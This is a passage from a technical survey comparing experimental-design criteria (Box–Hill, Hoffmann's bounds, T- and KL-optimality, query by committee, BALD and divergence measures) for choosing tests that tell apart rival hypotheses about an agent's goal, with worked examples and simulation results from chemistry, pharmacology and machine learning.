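$$\Gamma(t) = -\sum_g P(g)\log\sum_h P(h)\, e^{-D(p_g \| p_h)}.$$

This is an upper bound on the expected gain, although Hoffmann presents it as a lower bound. For two equally probable bell curves with variance 1 and means one unit apart, it gives 0.219 nats, while the true gain is about 0.11. It still improves on Box and Hill's bound, because it is never higher than theirs and cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. An almost excluded goal can therefore no longer dominate the score. The rare action in test 4 can still dominate it, since the four tests score 0, 0.155, 0.188 and 0.223.

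The second score replaces the entropy of the averaged prediction with a quantity that is never larger:

$$L(t) = -\sum_g P(g)\log\sum_y p_g(y)\,m(y) \;-\; \sum_g P(g)\,H(p_g).$$

This score is a true lower bound. When normal distributions with equal variances nearly coincide, it is too low by about 0.153 nats for each quantity measured, but a constant shortfall does not affect the ranking. For discrete responses, the shortfall varies. The score is exact for tests 1 and 2 but is −0.033 for test 3 and −0.061 for test 4, which ranks both below test 1, a worthless test.

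### Comparisons on chemical models

Hoffmann compared the criteria on the same 13 water–gas shift models, simulating each problem many times. Model 1 was the true one, and every problem began with ten experiments. The table shows how many more experiments each criterion needed to identify model 1 in 95% of repetitions.

| Models compared | Hunter–Reiner | Buzzi-Ferraris | Box–Hill | Hoffmann's Γ | Hoffmann's L |
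|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 4 | not reached | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 11 | 7 | 7 | not reached | 6 | 6 |
| All 13 | 8 | 7 | not reached | 6 | 6 |

With two models, the Box–Hill criterion did about as well as Hunter and Reiner's. With three, it failed to reach 95% in 8 of the 12 problems that the first ten experiments had not already solved. Adding model 5 to the comparison of models 1 and 2 made the criterion fail, even though the initial experiments alone were enough to tell model 5 from model 1. Hoffmann suspects that maximizing an upper bound causes the failures, but Γ is also an upper bound and performed well. A more likely cause is the one Meeter and colleagues described, in which huge divergences from a nearly excluded model outweigh its small probability.

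Olofsson and colleagues tested the criteria on four models of ammonia synthesis, starting from five measurements and allowing up to 40 more. They ran 100 simulations with each of three rules for declaring a winner. The table shows how often each combination of criterion and rule identified the true model.

| Rule for declaring a winner | Classical criterion | Jensen–Rényi | Random experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
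| Posterior probability of at least 0.999 | 81% (Box–Hill) | 87% | 2% |
| Chi-squared test rejects all other models | 81% (Buzzi-Ferraris) | 84% | 10% |
| Akaike weight of at least 0.999 | 100% (Akaike weights) | 100% | 73% |

Choosing experiments by any of these criteria was far better than choosing at random, but the criteria performed similarly. The rule for declaring a winner mattered more. With the Jensen–Rényi criterion, successful runs took an average of 22.2 further experiments under the posterior rule and 6.6 under the Akaike rule. But deciding sooner can lead to more errors. In 500 simulations with four models of chemical kinetics, the Akaike criterion and rule selected the wrong model 37.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for Box and Hill's criterion and rule.

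No criterion can make up for candidate models that the available experiments barely distinguish. In simulations on a set of biochemical network models, the Box–Hill procedure found the true model 15.9% of the time with four candidates and 89.5% of the time with three.

Meeter and colleagues ran the comparison closest to testing an agent, since its outcomes were discrete. One coin in a set had a different chance of landing heads, and the experimenter had to find it by choosing which coin to toss. With three coins, the Box–Hill criterion needed 140 tosses on average. A procedure by Herman Chernoff, which assumes that the leading hypothesis is true and chooses tests to separate it from the rival hardest to distinguish from it, needed 201. A modified version, which always tossed the coin second most likely to be the odd one, needed 115. Rare outcomes could not inflate one test's Box–Hill score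 above the others here, because every toss compared the same two probabilities of heads and only the weights on the hypotheses differed between tests.

### When the responses are discrete

The table gives each criterion's score for the four invented tests. Where a formula needs means and variances, an exit counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

| Criterion | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Choice |
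|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 3 |
| Box–Hill | 0 | 0.169 | 0.213 | 0.290 | 4 |
| Hunter–Reiner | 0 | 0.160 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 2 |
| Buzzi-Ferraris | 0 | 0.381 | 0.341 | 0.111 | 2 |
| Akaike weights | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.714 | 0.757 | 4 |
| Jensen–Rényi | 0 | 0.148 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Hoffmann's Γ | 0 | 0.155 | 0.188 | 0.223 | 4 |
| Hoffmann's L | 0 | 0.082 | −0.033 | −0.061 | 2 |

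Test 2's true gain is nearly the same as test 3's, so choosing it loses almost no information, while choosing test 4 loses more than half of the available information.

Box and Hill's aim also applies to discrete actions, but their reason for approximating does not. When the experimenter can list the possible responses, the exact gain takes less computation than the bound. With ten goals, the exact gain requires 11 entropies, while the bound requires 90 divergences. The bound can still be used to check the predictions. If it is many times the exact gain, some goal gives a tiny probability to an action that another goal allows, and the experimenter should find out where that probability came from before running the test.

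## T-optimality and KL-optimality

A hypothesis with adjustable parameters is hard to refute, because the experimenter can often refit it to an unwelcome result. In 1975 Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a design criterion, now called T-optimality, that allows for this. The experimenter takes one model as true, with known parameters, and gives the rival whatever parameters bring it closest to the true model. The best tests are those where even this fit is poor. KL-optimality is a later version that uses KL divergence.

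### Giving the rival its best fit

T-optimality scores a design rather than a single test. A design is a set of tests with a share of the trials for each, so shares of 0.3 and 0.7 turn 50 trials into 15 runs of one test and 35 of another. Let $w_t$ be the share of test $t$, $\mu_1(t)$ the average response that the true model predicts, and $\mu_2(t,\theta)$ the rival's prediction when its parameters are $\theta$. The criterion, as Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022) define it in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, is

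$$T = \min_\theta \sum_t w_t\,\big[\mu_1(t) - \mu_2(t,\theta)\big]^2,$$

and the experimenter looks for the design that makes $T$ as large as possible.

Suppose a level forks and a coin lies in one of the branches. A coin-seeker turns left with probability 0.9 when the coin is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right. Under the rival hypothesis, the agent turns left out of habit, with a fixed but unknown probability $\theta$ wherever the coin is. If every trial has the coin on the left, a habit with $\theta = 0.9$ fits perfectly and $T$ is zero. *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) states that, in general, a design with a minimum of zero cannot distinguish the two models. If a share $w$ of the trials has the coin on the left and the rest have it on the right, $T$ is $0.64\,w(1-w)$, which peaks at 0.16 when the experimenter divides the trials equally.

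The habit has one free parameter, and the best design uses two tests. More generally, Mogalle and colleagues note that there is always a T-optimal design that uses at most one more test than the rival has parameters.

*Optimal design of experiments for model discrimination* (Tommasi, 2024) shows that for linear models with normal errors, a T-optimal design maximizes the power of the standard F test, that is, the probability that the test rejects the rival when the rival is false.

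### Checking and improving a design

An equivalence theorem lets the experimenter check whether a design is the best possible without comparing it with every other one. Fit the rival to the design, then work out the squared difference between the two predictions in every available test. The design is T-optimal if and only if none of these squared differences exceeds $T$, which is their average over the design. (This version assumes that a single setting of the rival fits best. When several settings fit equally well, the theorem uses a suitable weighted average over them.)

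With equal shares of the trials, the best-fitting habit is $\theta = 0.5$ and the squared difference is 0.16 in both levels, so $T = 0.16$. If a third level puts the coin almost straight ahead, where a coin-seeker turns left with probability 0.6, the squared difference there is only 0.01, so the experimenter should give that level no trials.

The same comparison shows how to improve a design that fails the check. Tommasi describes the algorithm for the KL version, and it works in the same way here:

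1. Fit the rival to the current design. If 80% of the trials have the coin on the left and 20% have it on the right, the best-fitting habit is $\theta = 0.74$ and $T$ is 0.102.
2. Find the test with the largest squared difference. With the coin on the right, the predictions are 0.10 and 0.74, and the squared difference is 0.410.
3. Move trials to that test, in the amount that raises $T$ most. Here the experimenter cuts both shares by 37.5% and gives those trials to the level with the coin on the right, which makes the shares equal.
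4. Repeat until $T$ divided by the largest squared difference is close to 1, say above 0.99. This ratio is a guaranteed minimum for the design's efficiency, which is its $T$ as a fraction of the best achievable. The starting design had a ratio of 0.25 and an efficiency of 0.64.

When the list of tests is finite, the experimenter only has to choose the shares. Mogalle and colleagues find them with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. They begin with a few settings of the rival's parameters and solve for the shares. They then add the rival's best fit under those shares to the settings and solve again.

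### Squared differences between action probabilities

In the four invented tests, goals A (the coin) and B (the right-hand end) have no free parameters to fit, so $T$ is the squared difference between the two exit probabilities. This is the same as Hunter and Reiner's score, so test 2 also has the highest $T$.

These scores are based on the assumption that the noise is equally large in every test. A yes-or-no response with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for either goal in test 2 but 0.02 for a coin-seeker in test 3. A gap between small probabilities is therefore easier to detect than an equal gap near one half. Choosing test 2 loses almost no information here, but the loss can be larger in other cases. A test with exit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.0100 and one with 0.001 and 0.1 scores 0.0098, but the expected information gain is 0.005 nats for the first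 and 0.033 nats for the second.

Unordered actions cause a further problem because they have no mean until someone numbers them. The earlier level with three exits scored zero because both goals predicted the same mean, but a different numbering can make the means differ. Suppose one goal gives the left, middle and right exits probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. If the experimenter numbers these exits 1, 3 and 2, the means are 2.7 and 1.65, and the test scores 1.10.

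The experimenter can avoid this by treating each exit as a separate yes-or-no response and adding up the three squared differences. The total is 0.735 however the exits are numbered. This version still doesn't account for the difference in noise between common and rare actions.

### Replacing the squared difference

López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007), in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non-normal models*, solved both problems by comparing whole distributions instead of means. Their KL-optimality criterion is

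$$K = \min_\theta \sum_t w_t\, D\big(p_1(\cdot\mid t)\,\|\,p_2(\cdot\mid t,\theta)\big),$$

where $p_1$ is the true model's prediction and $p_2$ the rival's. If both predictions are normal with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$. Dividing by a constant does not change which design is best, so KL-optimality and T-optimality then agree.

Ponce de Leon and Atkinson had already extended T-optimality to yes-or-no responses in 1992, and Tommasi notes that KL-optimality gives the same designs as their version. The KL-optimality formula also covers any number of unordered actions, because the divergence is a sum over the actions and doesn't require numbering them. The level with three exits scores 1.36 nats if the first goal is true and 1.15 nats if the second is.

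The equivalence theorem and the algorithm also apply to KL-optimality, with divergences in place of squared differences. Aletti, May and Tommasi (2014), in *KL-optimum designs*, proved that the algorithm converges for generalized linear models, a family that includes the usual models of yes-or-no responses. The starting design must contain enough different tests to estimate the rival's parameters. In the forked-level example, equal shares are still best and give 0.368 nats per trial against the habit.

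Comparing means is not enough, as drug trials show. Doctors record whether a dose helps the patient and whether it harms them, which gives four possible outcomes. The safest useful dose depends on how benefit and harm are related. Tommasi describes a 2019 study that compared two models of this relationship, the Clayton and Gumbel copulas. Both leave the separate probabilities of benefit and harm unchanged, so the average of each response cannot distinguish them. With the Clayton copula as the true model, the KL-optimal design gave 58% of the patients the lowest dose and 42% the highest.

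### The choice of true goal

Because KL divergence is asymmetric, the experimenter's assumption about the true goal can change the choice of test.

| Test | Score if A (coin) is true | Score if B (right-hand end) is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 1.06 |

An experimenter who assumes the agent seeks the coin picks test 2, and one who assumes it seeks the right-hand end picks test 4. The scores are in nats per run. In test 4, each run without an exit favors the coin hypothesis by only 0.105 nats, while a single exit favors the right-hand-end hypothesis by 11.5 nats.

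A more practical way to compare the tests is by the number of runs they need. Suppose the experimenter starts from even odds and stops once the true goal reaches a probability of 99%, which takes 4.6 nats of evidence. If the agent seeks the coin, test 4 needs an average of 44 runs and test 2 needs 15. If the agent seeks the right-hand end, test 4 needs about 10 and test 2 needs 15. Test 3 also needs about 10, although its score is little more than half of test 4's. As with the Box–Hill criterion, test 4's score includes evidence beyond what the experimenter needs.

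Harman and Müller (2020), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets*, object that assuming one model is true is "counter to the very aim of the experiment". They compared designs for two models of how the drug sertraline slows an enzyme reaction. In competitive inhibition, the drug and the enzyme's normal target compete for the same site, and in noncompetitive inhibition they do not. Atkinson had computed two T-optimal designs, one assuming each model was true. Harman and Müller simulated 10,000 experiments of six measurements under each model and counted how often the data favored the correct model.

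| Model that generated the data | Design that assumes competitive | Design that assumes noncompetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 97.9% | 91.1% |
| Noncompetitive | 96.6% | 94.5% |

The design that assumed noncompetitive inhibition did worse even when that assumption was correct, probably because its parameter values were wrong. Atkinson set one of them to 5.16, while the simulations used an estimate of 12.06. Choosing which model to treat as true therefore also means choosing its parameter values, and an error in those values can matter more than choosing the wrong model.

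In *Optimal experimental design for model selection*, López-Fidalgo and Tommasi call the assumption of a true model "annoying" and recommend Bayesian methods to avoid it. Another remedy is to add the scores for the two directions. When both goals are fully specified, the sum ranks the tests exactly as the Box–Hill criterion does, so it picks test 4 again. *Impact of the Error Structure on the Design and Analysis* considers sequential designs, in which the experimenter updates the assumed parameter values as results come in.

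### Too few tests to estimate the larger model

A design that is good at rejecting the rival may be poor at estimating the true model's parameters. Dette and Titoff (2009) proved in *Optimal Discrimination Designs* that when the rival is linear with $m$ parameters, some T-optimal design uses only $m+1$ different tests, however many parameters the true model has. If the true model has more than $m+1$ parameters, such a design cannot estimate them all.

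In one of their examples, the true curve is $1 + x + x^3$, the rival is a straight line, and the experimenter can measure at any $x$ from −1 to 1. The line with the smallest maximum error misses the curve by 0.25 at the four points −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Every T-optimal design measures only at these points. Atkinson and Fedorov's algorithm finds a design that uses three of them, which is too few to estimate a cubic's four coefficients. Other T-optimal designs use all four points.

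Dette and Titoff simulated experiments with 50 measurements to see whether this matters. They compared the two kinds of T-optimal design with a Ds-optimal design, which aims for precise estimates of the larger model's extra coefficients. The F test needs four points, so they moved 2% of the measurements in the three-point design to a fourth. The design with the highest power varied with the sizes of the quadratic and cubic terms, even though Dette and Titoff had computed the T-optimal designs for a specific cubic curve and the Ds-optimal design used no such guess.

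The designs differed more in how accurately they estimated the coefficients. The table gives the mean squared errors when the true curve was the one the T-optimal designs assumed.

| Coefficient | Ds-optimal | T-optimal, four points | T-optimal, three points plus 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | 0.0103 |
| $x$ | 0.0290 | 0.0220 | 0.0324 |
| $x^2$ | 0.0120 | 0.0160 | 0.0545 |
| $x^3$ | 0.0360 | 0.0320 | 0.0766 |

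The four-point T-optimal design was about as accurate as the Ds-optimal one, so an experimenter who finds several T-optimal designs should prefer one with more tests.

Dette and Titoff also compared one exponential curve with a sum of two, as pharmacologists do when they follow a drug through the body. The T-optimal design had the highest power when both exponents had the same sign. But in the two cases they report in detail, the T-optimal design's mean squared errors were 1.7 to 20 times those of the Ds-optimal designs.

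The same problem affects KL-optimality. Tommasi compares two versions of a four-parameter dose–response curve, one with constant measurement error and one with error proportional to the response. The KL-optimal design uses only the lowest and highest doses, and two doses are too few to determine four parameters. One remedy is a compound criterion that combines a design's efficiency for discriminating between models with its efficiency for estimating their parameters. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) also treats discrimination and estimation as closely connected.

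For an AI agent, the extra parameters might describe how far it will detour for a coin. An experimenter who wants to learn both this distance and the agent's goal should not rely on a T-optimal design alone.

### Drug binding in a heart channel

*A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) starts from T-optimality and designs inputs for systems that change over time. The inputs steer the system into states where the candidate models make different predictions. An experimenter could try something similar within an episode by moving the coin while the agent is on its way.

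Patten-Elliott, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing experimental designs for model selection of ion channel drug-binding mechanisms*, studied the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart muscle cells. Some drugs block this channel, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. The study used 15 models of how drugs might bind to the channel, and each test was a sequence of voltages applied to the cell. The researchers first tried the many-model version of T-optimality, which maximizes the smallest difference between any two models. This often separated the two most similar models slightly, without regard to the other 13, so they maximized the median difference instead.

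They then simulated data from each of the 15 models in turn, fitted all of them, and counted a fit as very good if its log-likelihood was within 10,000 of the best. Each data set had about 80,000 points, and they chose the threshold as a visual aid. For the drug verapamil, the optimized voltages left far fewer models with very good fits than a standard sequence did, and the true model was always among them. In a second set of simulations, they deliberately used the wrong model of the channel, a part that all 15 binding models share. The true binding model then had a very good fit in only 8 of the 15 cases.

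Rival goal hypotheses share an account of how the agent perceives its surroundings and how well it acts. If that account is wrong, a test chosen to separate the goals may support the wrong goal.

### Goals with and without free parameters

A goal hypothesis that fixes every action probability has no free parameters to minimize over, so KL-optimality ranks the tests by $D(p_A \| p_B)$, a one-way divergence from the goal assumed to be true. A design's score is the average of its tests' scores, so the best design gives every trial to the highest-scoring test. Harman and Müller's closely related criterion behaves the same way when they compare a straight line with an exponential curve. When they allowed the parameters to vary very little, the best design put all six measurements at one point. With wider ranges, it spread them over two or three points.

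Putting every trial into one test is risky if the prediction for that test might be wrong. It also doesn't use the goals' prior probabilities. Expected information gain does, and it doesn't require the experimenter to name a true goal, so it is the better default for a list of fully specified goals. The one-way divergence is useful when the experimenter already has a leading hypothesis and wants to rule out a particular rival. Chernoff's procedure for finding the odd coin does this at every step.

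The minimization is useful when a hypothesis has free parameters, as with the habit of turning left or an agent of unknown competence $\beta$. With it, a test scores zero if the rival could fully explain the result by changing those parameters. With the coin always on the left, fixing the habit at $\theta = 0.5$ would give a squared difference of 0.16, even though a habit of 0.9 would explain the same behavior perfectly.

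The result depends on which parameter values the experimenter allows. If the habit must lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a design that only uses trials with the coin on the left gives $T = 0.04$ instead of zero. If the agent may have a different habit for every level, the rival can match any behavior and $T$ is zero for every design. The experimenter therefore has to decide before testing how much a goal hypothesis's parameters may vary to fit the results. The same decision is needed for Bayesian versions of the criterion and for versions that compare more than two models, such as the one in *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015).

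## Committee disagreement and how to separate it from policy randomness

Machine-learning researchers often use a simpler rule than these criteria. They keep several hypotheses that fit the data so far and ask the question on which those hypotheses disagree most. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced this method for hypotheses that predict a definite answer to every question. Goal hypotheses about a stochastic agent predict only probabilities, so two goals that predict the same probabilities can seem to disagree.

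### Splitting the list in half

Seung and colleagues assumed a hidden rule that answers yes or no to any input. Their method forms a committee by drawing an even number of candidate rules at random from those that fit every answer so far. It then looks for an input that splits the committee evenly between yes and no. As the committee grows, this input comes close to one that eliminates half of the remaining rules whatever the answer, which yields 0.693 nats, the most information a yes-or-no answer can give.

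The simplest example is a game in which the player finds a number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it lies above or below a chosen point. Once the player has narrowed the number down to an interval of length 0.1, a random question yields only 0.05 nats on average, because it usually falls outside the interval, whereas a question at the midpoint yields 0.693. The player's error therefore falls exponentially with the number of committee questions, but only in inverse proportion to the number of random ones. Freund, Seung and colleagues showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992) that a committee of two also makes the error fall exponentially, as long as the information gain per question stays above some positive minimum.

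### Three ways to score disagreement

Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the common scores. Suppose the committee has $C$ members, and $V(y)$ of them predict response $y$. Vote entropy is

$$-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\log\frac{V(y)}{C}.$$

Soft vote entropy uses each member's probabilities instead of a single vote, and is the entropy of their mean, $\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c p_c(y)$. The third score is the average KL divergence from the members' predictions to that mean, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c D(p_c \,\|\, \bar p)$. Settles found no agreement on how large a committee should be, though committees of two or three have worked well in practice.

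To calculate vote entropy, the experimenter has to turn each goal's action probabilities into a vote, either by sampling one action or by taking the most likely one. The table gives scores for the four invented tests, with goals A (the coin) and B (the right-hand end) as the committee's two members.

| Test | Vote entropy, sampled actions (average) | Vote entropy, most likely actions | Soft vote entropy | Average KL to the mean |
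|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | undefined (tie) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.402 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0 | 0.440 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.036 |

### Disagreement that is only noise

With sampled actions, the worthless test 1 scores higher than test 3, the most informative of the four. Both goals predict the same coin flip in test 1, so the actions sampled from them differ half the time even though the predictions are identical. Sampling many actions per goal and pooling them does not help, because vote entropy then approaches soft vote entropy, which ties test 1 with test 2 at the maximum.

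The averaged prediction is 50–50 in both tests, so no formula that uses only that average can distinguish them. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a recent proof that this limitation holds in general. The experimenter has to look at the individual predictions.

The total uncertainty about the response (the entropy of the averaged prediction) is the sum of policy randomness and information about the goal, as in the formula for expected information gain. Information about the goal makes up none of the total in test 1, 12% in test 2, 19% in test 3 and 18% in test 4. Seung and colleagues could ignore policy randomness because their rules were deterministic.

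Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed scoring questions only by the information they provide. Their method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), looks for a question whose answer is hard to predict overall, even though each hypothesis assigns high probability to one answer. When the hypotheses are weighted by their posterior probabilities, the BALD score is the expected information gain.

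Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing training examples for a classifier. Committee votes and maximum entropy sampling, which scores only total uncertainty, both did badly on an artificial data set with a block of randomly labeled points on the boundary between the classes. Maximum entropy sampling matched BALD on a data set without noise and on many real data sets. Houlsby and colleagues take the real-data results as a sign that those data sets had little noise, which an experimenter cannot assume when testing a stochastic agent.

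Researchers now use BALD to choose between models in an explicit list. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, apply it to rival models of an environment. In one of their mazes, both models predict a fair coin flip whenever the agent waits, so waiting is the equivalent of test 1.

### Weights and near-duplicates

Average KL to the mean equals expected information gain exactly when each member is weighted by its posterior probability. Settles's formula weights the members equally. That is correct for the four tests, where each goal has a probability of 0.5, but it can favor the wrong test once results change those probabilities. If the right-hand end goal has reached a probability of 0.9, the expected gain is 0.030 nats from test 2 and 0.026 from test 3. With equal weights, their scores would still be 0.082 and 0.085, which would favor test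 3.

Duplicates distort the weights in the same way. Suppose the experimenter lists "run right" and "reach the right-hand end" as separate goals, and both make the same predictions as goal B. If the three members are weighted equally, the behavior they predict gets a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2, and test 2 now scores higher than test 3 (0.073 versus 0.070). For a written list, the experimenter can correct this by dividing the original probability among the duplicates. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) shows how to use unequal weights with a noisy respondent. To find the right causal diagram, it asks an expert about pairs of variables, weights each candidate diagram by its current probability, and subtracts the noise expected in the expert's answers.

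Duplicates are harder to spot when the members are neural networks. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, found that their sampled networks clustered around similar, mediocre predictions. BALD then picks questions that distinguish these samples, even if none of them is good. The paper's method counts only pairs of networks whose predictions differ on enough inputs, and it lowers this threshold as accuracy improves.

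An experimenter could ignore near-identical goals in the same way, but should not copy the rest of their formula. It compares the probability of each response with that of the member's most likely response, so a fair coin flip scores zero but a biased one does not. If the agent would take the exit with probability 0.7 under either goal, the test cannot distinguish the goals, yet it scores 0.122, higher than test 3 at 0.079.

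### When votes hide a difference

Voting by most likely action avoids sampling noise but discards too much information about the probabilities. In test 3, the exit is not the more likely choice under either goal, so the votes agree and the score is zero. The votes also agree if the agent takes an exit with probability 0.51 under one goal and 0.95 under another, although such a test would provide 0.138 nats, more than any of the four tests does. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 give the maximum vote entropy but only 0.0002 nats of information.

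Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, defend this kind of voting using the example of a machine that flips coins of different colors. The learner pays to see each flip and wants to predict heads or tails for each color. The table shows the probability of heads according to each of four committee members. The vote entropies, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from the paper. The last column shows the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from the committee mean.

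| Color | Probability of heads | Vote entropy | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.085 |

They argue that the learner should not request red flips, because every member already predicts heads and more data will not change that. This makes sense if only the prediction matters. An experimenter who wants to know which member is right should choose green, which provides 17 times as much information as blue. An experimenter comparing goal hypotheses normally does need to know which one is right, because two goals can make the same action most likely in one test and lead to very different behavior elsewhere.

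### How many samples each goal needs

An experimenter who cannot calculate a goal's action probabilities has to estimate them, for example by running a simulated agent that has the goal. Houlsby and colleagues note that entropies are hard to estimate from samples without bias. A small sample usually looks less spread out than the distribution it came from. An agent that picks between two exits with equal probability will look perfectly predictable after a single run.

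This error makes tests look more informative than they are. With $K$ possible responses and $n$ samples per goal, the estimated entropy of each prediction is too low by about $(K-1)/2n$. The averaged prediction pools the samples from all $G$ goals, so when the goals behave alike its entropy is too low by only $1/G$ of that amount. Subtracting one from the other leaves a worthless test with an average score of about

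$$\frac{(K-1)(G-1)}{2Gn}.$$

For test 1, the exact average is 0.347 nats with one sample per goal, which is the sampled vote in the first table. It falls to 0.063 with 5 samples, 0.027 with 10 and 0.003 with 100. Scores are inflated more for tests with more possible responses. With ten goals, 20 equally likely responses and 100 samples per goal, a test that cannot distinguish the goals scores about 0.086 nats, as much as test 3's true score.

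The experimenter can measure this bonus by repeatedly shuffling the goal labels on the samples and recalculating the score each time. Shuffling breaks any real link between goal and response, so the average shuffled score estimates the score expected from chance alone. Subtracting this average from the original score removes most of the bias when the goals produce similar behavior, but the score still varies from sample to sample.

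That variation matters most when there are many candidate tests, because the highest score may be due to chance. Suppose the experimenter is choosing between test 2 and 100 worthless tests like test 1. With 20 samples per goal, the highest-scoring worthless test typically gets about 0.09 nats, above test 2's true score of 0.082. With 100 samples per goal, it gets about 0.02, while the estimate for test 2 usually falls between 0.03 and 0.14. About 100 samples per goal in each test are thus enough to distinguish test 2 from the worthless tests. Establishing that test 3 is better than test 2 would take about 60,000, so an experimenter should treat those two as tied.

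Murjani and Patel derive a similar requirement in a different way. They ignore differences below a tolerance, because two sets of estimated probabilities almost always differ slightly even when the true ones are equal. They prove that a suitable tolerance exists if no estimate is off by more than a quarter of the smallest real difference. In test 2 the probabilities differ by 0.40, so each estimate can be off by at most 0.10. Getting both estimates that close with 95% confidence takes about 105 samples per goal.

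### How well the separation works in practice

Machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for the equivalent of policy randomness and "epistemic uncertainty" for the part that more knowledge would remove. They disagree about whether current methods can tell the two apart. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which the two estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The researchers behind the benchmark concluded that the methods had failed to separate the two. The 2026 paper also reports that the result depends on training, with a correlation of 0.985 for a pretrained network but 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

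Other studies are just as divided. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different methods to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, yet the rank correlation between the estimates reached 0.91 in one model. In object tracking, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.048. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports success in separating the two, with epistemic estimates that follow the model's errors and aleatoric estimates that follow ambiguity in the input.

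The correlation between the two estimates is a poor measure of success, however, because the true quantities may themselves be correlated. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 data sets for which they could calculate the true values. The true correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty averaged as much as 0.42, depending on how they defined epistemic uncertainty, so part of the overlap in earlier studies was probably real. Across the 17 methods they tested, the estimates' rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, the part that BALD needs. The methods with the least excess overlap were not always the most accurate. In an extreme case, one set of runs in *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised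 Latent Variable Models* produced two estimates with a correlation of only about 0.2, but the epistemic estimate had almost no correlation with the model's errors (0.03 at most).

An experimenter who lists the goals and their weights avoids much of this difficulty, which arises because neural-network methods have to approximate both. The experimenter can then compute the split exactly, but it describes the experimenter's beliefs rather than the agent. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress this distinction in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). In test 3, the policy randomness of 0.354 nats is an average over the two goals. The agent has only one of them, so its real randomness is 0.098 nats if it seeks the coin and 0.611 nats if it is heading for the right-hand end.

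Bickford Smith and colleagues also found that the BALD score can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty will eventually disappear as data accumulate. In the experiments they examined, total uncertainty was often a better estimate, yet BALD chose more useful training data. They suggest that BALD works because it tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters. An experimenter choosing one test at a time needs to know this more than how much uncertainty will eventually disappear.

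## Which divergence should score the difference between two predictions

The criteria so far do not all measure the difference between two predictions in the same way. Box and Hill's criterion adds the KL divergences in both directions, KL-optimality uses one direction, and expected information gain compares each prediction with the average of the two. The choice of measure alone can change which test ranks first, and statisticians have several others. In the table, $p$ and $q$ are the action distributions that two goals predict, and $m$ is their average.

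| Measure | Formula | Range | Value when $q$ rules out an action that $p$ allows | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | Finite | Error of the best guess after one run |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\sum p\log\tfrac{p}{m}+\tfrac12\sum q\log\tfrac{q}{m}$ | 0 to log 2 | Finite | Information from one run |
| Squared Hellinger distance | $1-\sum\sqrt{pq}$ | 0 to 1 | Finite | Same ranking as Bhattacharyya |
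| Bhattacharyya distance | $-\log\sum\sqrt{pq}$ | 0 to ∞ | Finite if they share an action | Simple upper limit on the error |
| Chernoff information | $\max_{0\le s\le1}\big(-\log\sum p^s q^{1-s}\big)$ | 0 to ∞ | Finite if they share an action | Speed at which the error falls over many runs |
| KL divergence | $\sum p\log\tfrac{p}{q}$ | 0 to ∞ | Infinite | Average evidence per run if $p$ is true |
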